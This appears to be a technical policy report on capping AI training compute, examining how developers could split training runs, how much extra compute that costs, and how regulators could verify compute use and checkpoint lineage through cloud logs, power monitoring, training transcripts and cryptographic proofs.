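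Meterez and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 32 times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter usually considered the best use of compute. With settings chosen early in the run, a constant learning rate plus averaging stayed within 0.0051 of separately tuned cosine runs at every later length they checked. With a 300-million-parameter model trained to 16 times the usual amount, the method did slightly better than cosine. A developer using it would have a nearly finished model at any moment and could still continue the run. The experiments left out weight decay, a common technique that shrinks parameters during training, and the researchers caution that including it might change the result.

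*WSM* (2025) replaces learning-rate decay with a merge of saved checkpoints after training, which lets a developer try different decays without retraining.

Developers of complete models now use open-ended schedules too. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main run kept at a constant learning rate. When the project needed a finished model, it copied a checkpoint and lowered the rate only on the copy, while the main run continued. In the project's preliminary test, lowering the rate over the last fifth of 100,000 steps gave a lower loss than a cosine schedule. *Thomson* (2026) describes continued pretraining with a slowly falling rate that the developer can extend without a sudden change, followed by a final decay over the last 20% of the tokens.

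Short decays may not suit every run. *Puro-2B* (2026) found that longer runs do better with longer decays, and its developers lowered the learning rate over 960 billion tokens. A run with a long decay spends less time in the stage before the decay, when it is easiest to extend.

It is also hard to tell how good a model is before the decay. The loss stays fairly flat while the learning rate is constant and drops sharply once the rate falls. *Through the River* (2025) describes this as an obstacle to forecasting the final result. A regulator that tested a pre-decay checkpoint at the end of a compliance period would underestimate what the developer could make from it with a little more training.

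### Continuing with new data

Developers often continue training a model because they have new text. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection. During the second stage, 5% of the text came from the Pile again, a technique called replay. They compared these models with others trained from scratch on 600 billion tokens of both collections mixed, which took the same total compute.

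| Model and training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters, two stages | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| 405 million parameters, one run | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 9.6 billion parameters, two stages | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 9.6 billion parameters, one run | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

The two-stage models were slightly better on the newer text and worse on the older text, which they had partly forgotten. Without replay, the larger model's average loss was 1.99, so repeating a little old text removed most of the difference from the single run. When half the second stage was replay, the smaller model matched the single run at 2.35.

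That suggests the order of the data caused much of the harm. A developer that split a run only because of a cap could use the same mixture of text throughout, so the gap of 0.02 probably overstates how much splitting would harm its model.

Across a set of standard tests, the larger two-stage model averaged 47.7% and the single-run model 48.0%, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the two-stage model scored 28.8% and the single-run model 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models were trained on too little text for this test, and they cite later work that used the same techniques without a drop. They ran each experiment only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

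Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, are more pessimistic. In more than 450 runs, on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, they found that the longer the first stage had lasted, the less each further token helped in the second. Their formula for the final loss is

L = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better starting point but brings its exponent closer to zero, so the loss falls more slowly during that stage. Starting from a checkpoint with a high learning rate didn't remove this effect.

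This is good evidence that an old model won't learn a new subject as easily as a fresh one. It is weaker evidence about splitting a run, because the first stage in these tests used general web text and the second used computer code or mathematics. An uninterrupted run also gains less from each further token as it goes on, and the study didn't compare split and uninterrupted runs on unchanged data.

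### Training branches and combining them

A developer can also divide training into parts that run side by side. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) starts from one pretrained model, copies it several times and trains each copy on a different subject, such as mathematics or code. The copies do not need to communicate during this stage. The developer then merges them into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and trains the merged model further. An earlier method, Branch-Train-Merge, keeps the copies separate, picks those that suit a given input and averages their predictions.

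A compute-matched comparison with one long run has to count the compute used to train the original model once, plus the compute for every branch and for the joint training at the end. Even a fair comparison would differ somewhat from a test of stopping and resuming, because the merged model has more parameters than the original and the method relies on giving each branch different text. The results are therefore evidence that developers can do a good deal of training in separate pieces, but not that they could split any run this way and get the same model.

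Merging can also repair damage from continued training. *Thomson* reports that continued pretraining weakened its model's ability to handle long texts. Merging models, followed by post-training on long texts and reinforcement learning, restored most of that ability, so the developers dropped a separate training stage they had designed to recover it.

### Enlarging a model before training it further

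Allowances that grow each year would let developers train increasingly large models, and they might want to build each new model from the old one. The simplest way to make a model deeper is to copy its layers and stack the copies on top. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) tested this on models with 1.1 billion parameters. Compared with training from scratch on 100 billion tokens, stacking increased training speed by 49.1%, so it would reach the same point with about a third less computation. Making the layers wider gave no notable advantage.

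Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, had more success with widening. They multiplied the old parameters by 0.4, padded them with zeros to fit the larger model, and added random noise to all the parameters. This disrupted the old model's behaviour but worked better than methods that preserve it, apparently because the new parameters could then learn something different from the old ones.

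Doubling the number of parameters worked most reliably, but beyond some larger factor the old model did not help. The advantage over training from scratch was clearest when the enlarged model trained on no more than 20 tokens per parameter, and it shrank as training went on. Liew and Kato saw the same pattern when they stacked a 0.5-billion-parameter model into one with 1 billion. The enlarged model led at first, but a model trained from scratch eventually overtook it. Many developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter, so enlarging an old model may gain them little.

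In their main comparison, Mallik and colleagues leave out the compute used to train the old model, which a lineage total would include. Training a model half the size on 20 tokens per parameter takes a quarter of the compute needed to train the full-sized model at the same ratio. Enlarging the smaller model would therefore reduce the lineage total only if it saved more than 25% of the compute needed to train the full-sized model from scratch.

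### How much extra compute splitting would need

A scaling law can express a difference in loss as an equivalent amount of extra training. In the widely used Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens, D, is B/D^β. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) gives the constants as B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The estimates that follow are this report's calculations from published losses; the studies did not report them.

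A three-stage training run by Wen and colleagues ended at 200 billion tokens with a loss at most 0.006 above that of an uninterrupted run.

1. At 200 billion tokens, B/D^β is 0.2813.
2. To make up the gap, further training has to lower this to 0.2753.
3. The number of tokens must therefore grow by a factor of (0.2813/0.2753)^(1/0.28), or about 1.08.

The model stays the same size, so 8% more tokens means 8% more compute. Ending the same run after two stages, at 100 billion tokens, gives almost 7%. The same method gives much higher figures for the less favourable experiments:

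| Experiment | Total tokens | Gap in loss | Extra compute to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages with short decays (Wen and colleagues) | 100 billion | At most 0.006 | At most 7% |
| Three stages with short decays (Wen and colleagues) | 200 billion | At most 0.006 | At most 8% |
| Two stages with different data, 9.6 billion parameters (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 600 billion | 0.02 | 44% |
| Two full cosine schedules (Wen and colleagues) | 100 billion | 0.04 | 56% |

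The 44% is especially uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues rounded their losses to two decimal places, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, and the extra compute from 19% to 75%. The constants also come from models trained on other text. All four estimates assume that the split model would keep improving at the normal rate.

The experiments are also much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest controlled comparison, the 9.6-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, used about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 3,000 times less than a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest three-stage run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 70,000 times less. Long training at a high learning rate may be less stable in bigger models, and none of these comparisons split a long reinforcement learning run. Larger models that companies have continued training, such as Kimi K2.5, provide some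 reassurance, but nobody has published equivalent models trained without interruption for comparison.

If the 8% figure held at frontier scale, it would do little to deter developers from splitting runs. Allowances that grow by 58% a year grow by 8% in about two months, while a developer that splits a run in three can put up to three times the single-run limit into one model. Even the least efficient method in the table would leave the developer better off. By the same formula, the model trained with two cosine schedules of 50 billion tokens each is about as good as one trained on 67 billion tokens without a break, which is a third more than a cap of 50 billion tokens per run would allow.

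## Detecting split runs and verifying when compute was used

Small experiments suggest that a developer could split a run in three with about 8% more compute. An increase that small won't deter anyone, so a cap would depend on inspectors noticing split runs. For every run, an inspector has to establish how much compute it used, on which dates, and which checkpoint it started from. Cloud companies already record much of the information about compute and dates for billing, but hardly anyone outside a developer records the starting checkpoint.

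### The evidence each rule needs

| Rule | What the inspector must establish | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual | How many operations the developer performed between two dates | Dated usage logs from every cluster |
| Start-date | When the first parameter update took place, and the run's total | A dated record of the starting parameters |
| Completion-date | When the last update took place, and the run's total | A dated record of the final checkpoint, plus usage logs |
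| Lineage ceiling | Every ancestor of the model, and the compute used on each | A chain of checkpoints back to random parameters |

Accrual is the easiest rule to check. If the logs record 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training before New Year, it doesn't matter how many runs the developer split that into or where each run started.

Under the date rules, the inspector needs to date individual events, but the usual tool, a published hash, proves only that a file existed by a certain date. If a developer publishes a checkpoint's hash on 5 January, the checkpoint could still have existed since November. To prove that a run's starting parameters are no older than 5 January, the developer would have to generate them from something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that the regulator published that morning.

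Developers want early start dates when allowances are shrinking, and a published hash is enough to prove one. They want late start dates when allowances are growing, so the regulator would need the random number. No similar method works for the end of a run, because a random number issued in January would prove only that some training took place in January. The inspector would also need usage logs showing what the chips were doing in December, so a completion-date rule requires most of the records that accrual does.

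Chip reservations provide a rough check on start dates. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has reserved its chips and settled the run's configuration between a few days and two weeks before training begins.

### Adding up a customer's workloads

The most detailed method for finding split training comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. "Compute structuring" is their name for splitting or disguising computing work to avoid regulation, by analogy with splitting cash deposits. Their method relies on five assumptions:

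- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- Those companies can record each workload's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to one another or to a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months.

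The second and third are close to current practice. Seferis and Fist say that companies have only partly implemented the reporting, and that the main obstacle is getting countries to cooperate.

The cloud company first classifies each workload. If the customer declares it as training, the company accepts that. Otherwise, the company compares three measurements with set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload over all three limits counts as training, one over some of them as "potentially training", and one under all of them as non-training. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold because a split run consists of small pieces. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the suggested limit is 10²⁴.

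The second step is to collect the workloads that could be training and add up those that follow one another, for every time interval between the start of a customer's earliest workload and the end of its latest. The customer faces an inspection if the combined operations reach the legal threshold or the combined rate is too high.

The rate limit is meant to be so low that nobody could train a frontier model below it in under three or four years. Seferis and Fist don't give a figure, but their example threshold implies one. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so

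10²⁶ operations ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations per second

A customer that always stays below this rate needs more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, however it divides the work. Suppose a customer runs four workloads of 3 × 10²⁵ operations one after another, each lasting three months. Their total passes the threshold in the tenth month, but the rate test would flag the customer during the first workload, because each workload runs at about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

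Workloads that run side by side are harder to connect. The method adds them together if they exchange a lot of data, since the parts of a normal training run constantly send each other updates. Newer training techniques need much less communication, about 500 times less in tests on small models. Seferis and Fist argue that the remaining traffic would still be large and regular enough to notice at frontier scale. The one failure case they name is training whose parts need almost no communication.

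Other researchers are less confident. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that the newer techniques make parallel splitting significantly more feasible, but that it is unclear how likely anyone is to try. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if the trend continues.

Seferis and Fist report no field trial. They go through scenarios and argue that the method would catch each one, so they have no measured detection or false-alarm rate. They also note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training, and someone would have to keep revising the thresholds as training methods improve.

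### From a one-time threshold to a yearly allowance

The method is designed for a threshold that a model crosses once. Seferis and Fist consider a three-year delay "effectively safe" because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. That is reasonable while frontier training compute grows four- or fivefold a year, or at least 64-fold in three years. Under a cap that grew by 58% a year, it would grow only about fourfold in that time, so a developer that took three years to secretly exceed the limit would still have a model close to the frontier.

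The rate test is also less useful for an allowance. A yearly allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP averages about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s over the year. A developer that stays below that rate all year is within the allowance, but so is one that trains at twice that rate for five months and then stops. The regulator therefore has to add up what each developer used.

The method's input is a list of workloads that are running or booked, but an allowance also covers everything that finished earlier in the year, so the regulator needs to keep records of workloads after they finish. Under accrual, the regulator could discard most of these records once it had closed the year's accounts and settled any disputes. A lineage ceiling would require it to keep a checkpoint's record for as long as anyone might train from that checkpoint, which could be many years.

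The records also have to cover a developer's compute use across different cloud companies. Suppose a developer with an allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP uses 6 × 10²⁶ with one company by June and 5 × 10²⁶ with another by December. Each company sees a customer well within the limit, and only a shared register would show that the developer is 10% over. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on which Seferis and Fist build, considers it relatively straightforward to detect training spread across one company's data centres, but detecting training spread across several companies needs further work on both technology and rules.

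If a developer sells its cluster in July, the compute it used before the sale should stay on its own account, and the buyer should start counting from the sale. A developer that sells a checkpoint, however, has to transfer the checkpoint's whole compute record along with the parameters. Otherwise, a model the buyer trains from that checkpoint would appear to have used none of the earlier compute.

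A yearly allowance removes the false alarms that come from adding up unrelated runs. Suppose a university rents chips for three unrelated research groups, and each trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a single-run cap or a lineage ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, the combined 1.2 × 10²⁶ would be a false alarm, and an inspector would need evidence about checkpoints to clear the university. Under a yearly allowance, the regulator wants the combined figure because unrelated models count too.

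Either kind of limit can still flag work that isn't training. A thousand chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s are enough to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the method, read literally, would require an inspection of anyone who rented 2,000 such chips for an afternoon, even for a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer real cases, and assume these won't cost much because few companies can afford frontier training. But they leave the final judgement to an inspector. A regulator that automatically counted "potentially training" workloads against an allowance would take compute away from people who had trained nothing.

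Better classification of workloads would help, because, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out, the defence against splitting fails if customers can disguise training as other work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for showing that a data centre is not doing frontier training. They test for a property that the paper argues is natural when serving customers but impossible in frontier training, and they don't require developers to reveal confidential details.

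### Checking that the records are true and complete

Logs are useful only if they cover all the chips and have not been falsified. Erben and colleagues treat under-reported compute and undeclared training runs as separate problems with different remedies.

To check a declared run, a regulator could compare the estimate based on hardware with the one based on parameters and tokens, and perhaps with a third based on energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which is tolerable for a reporting threshold. But under a cap that grows by 58% a year, a factor of two equals 18 months of growth, so comparing estimates would catch only crude cheating.

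The regulator could also ask the cloud company for its records. That wouldn't help much when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as they are for some of the largest developers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or developers to volunteer the data. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, who could report a mislabelled run that looks normal in the logs. They also suggest estimating a model's compute from its test scores, which could at least identify suspicious models for a closer look.

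For undeclared runs, they propose that cloud companies identify large customers and that regulators keep a map of large clusters. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster at that limit, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A developer capped at 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore exceed its cap on a cluster too small to report, so the reporting limit would have to be much lower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors must also rule out undeclared work on clusters they already know about.

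One way to check for hidden compute use is to account for all of a cluster's time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up all declared and verified uses and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. The difference is the most computation that anyone could have hidden.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, can perform 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. If the inspector has verified that 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP went to training and serving customers, 1.6 × 10²⁶ is unaccounted for. But if the chips could have reached 50% utilisation, the gap is 4.8 × 10²⁶, three times as large. Recalculating intermediate results adds to the uncertainty. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a run on which the chips performed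 1.5 × 10²⁵.

Electricity meters provide evidence that doesn't pass through the operator's own software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that looks for the regular fluctuations that training steps cause in a data centre's power use. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the most effective hiding strategy tested, it detected at least 87% over a full day of observation. A dated power record could therefore help show whether a cluster was training in December, though nobody has reported a test at a real frontier data centre.

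Measuring how much training took place is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than others. Under much stricter conditions, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. For a cluster at 40% utilisation, 5.9% of capacity is nearly 15% of the compute used, or three and a half months of growth at 58% a year.

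### Proving where a checkpoint came from

Even a complete usage log may show that a developer used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a run without showing whether the run began from random parameters or from last year's model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a monitoring system that addresses this. Software built into each AI chip would record, at random moments, a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and regular checkpoints. When an inspector picked a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained the hashes found on it. Governments would also track who owned each chip, to prevent training on secret stockpiles.

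Inspectors would check only a sample of chips. Shavit considered a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

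A sampled hash from before the run reached the limit isn't evidence of a breach, since the developer could have stopped there. The sampling guarantee therefore applies only to runs at least twice the size of the limit. Shavit suggests that inspectors could compensate by targeting a lower threshold.

He also foresaw that a developer might report one long run as several short ones. The remedy is to require every run to start from parameters that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. An inspector can regenerate those parameters and compare them with the ones the run started from. If applied strictly, this rule would ban all continued training. Under a lineage ceiling, a run could instead start from either a seed or a registered checkpoint, whose compute would count toward the new run's total.

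Shavit left open how to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. Re-running the whole training would cost as much as the original, and tiny hardware differences would make the result diverge anyway. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, combined three cheaper checks:

1. The inspector re-runs a few short stretches between saved checkpoints and sees whether each ends in nearly the right place.
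2. The inspector tests whether each checkpoint predicts the text it has supposedly just seen unusually well. Models briefly memorise recent training data, so an invented checkpoint fails this test.
3. The developer derives the random starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which makes it very hard to work backwards from a finished model to a false history.

In one experiment, which resembles concealing an ancestor run, they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another and presented the result as a single training history. The parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. An inspector could then re-run the training around the join to confirm the forgery.

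The second and third checks used only 1.3% of the original training compute, though re-running stretches of training takes more compute on top of that. The main tests used a model with 124 million parameters trained on 8.8 billion tokens, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about 15 million times less than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Choi and colleagues say that their method can miss small additions of data and doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. That is a large gap for models such as Cursor's Composer, which had a lot of reinforcement learning after their base training.

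### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In much of the newer work, the developer still commits to records first and a verifier checks random samples later. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) logs every parameter update in a signed record that the developer can only add to, and replays about 1% of the updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long to train, which would add about seven weeks to a nine-month run. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the protected program that signs the records, which is a strong assumption when the developer controls the machines.

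The verifier must also have the run's exact starting state. If a run starts from an old checkpoint, its record therefore proves only what happened after that checkpoint. An inspector would need an equally good record for each earlier run, with each run's final checkpoint matching the next run's starting state.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give a formula for how many samples to take. The developer commits to its checkpoints after each pass through the data, and only then does the verifier draw the stretches to re-run. If a share s of the stretches is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

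1 − (1 − s)^k

If a tenth of a run is fabricated, 22 checks give the verifier a 90% chance of detecting it. If only a hundredth is fabricated, the verifier needs 230 checks for the same chance, although the smaller fabrication also gains the developer less under a cap.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that their system wrongly rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of model. At 4.4%, a regulator checking 200 honest runs a year would make about nine false accusations. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters. The verifier also had to train a reference model of its own, so the full process took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining once. That would be impractical for a frontier model, but re-running only the sampled stretches took under 1.5 seconds per submission in these tests.

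Cryptography offers stronger guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the model or data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that includes public hashes of the starting and final checkpoints and shows that the declared training leads from one to the other, which is the link a lineage rule needs. But the method covers only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves most of the model unchanged. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for a whole run.

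*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed extending such proofs to frontier pretraining. Before the run, the developer would publish a combined hash of the model's design, the dataset and the starting parameters. A "genesis proof" would tie that hash to the actual cluster. During training, independent devices would record traffic between the machines, and an auditor could demand proof of any recent step. As the run went on, the developer could also prove that its total compute was still below a limit.

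They estimate that this would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Earlier zero-knowledge methods would have multiplied the cost by about 500,000. They expect a working proof of concept to take around 36 months. So far it is a design with 13 open problems, and it covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It therefore couldn't yet verify the base training behind the best-documented cases of continued training, which used those two models.

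Some proofs require less computation but don't cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove how well a committed model performs on tests that an auditor chooses afterwards. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training, but the proof can't show how much compute the training used or what starting point it used.

The working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic, having developers commit to their records, and re-running random samples on isolated machines. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. This order seems more realistic, given that *OVIG* (2026) still describes cryptographic proofs as burdensome for routine large-model training, and exact replay as difficult on systems optimised for speed.

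### Ancestry without records

When a developer has kept no transcript, an inspector can still compare the models themselves. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* distinguished three descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models of similar design. Its score is symmetric, so it can show that two checkpoints have a common ancestor but not which came first. It also does not estimate the compute used between them. The method requires the parameters of both models, and their designs must be compatible.

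Another approach is to reconstruct the whole family tree of a set of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) does this, but assumes that the verifier already has a complete list of the tasks used to fine-tune them. That is plausible when developers publish good documentation, but less so when a developer is hiding a training stage.

Weight comparisons are most useful for checking a declaration. If a developer says that a model started from random parameters but the model matches an older checkpoint, the declaration is probably false, and the inspector can demand the logs and intermediate checkpoints needed to work out how much compute to add. The inspector needs a copy of the older checkpoint to make this comparison.
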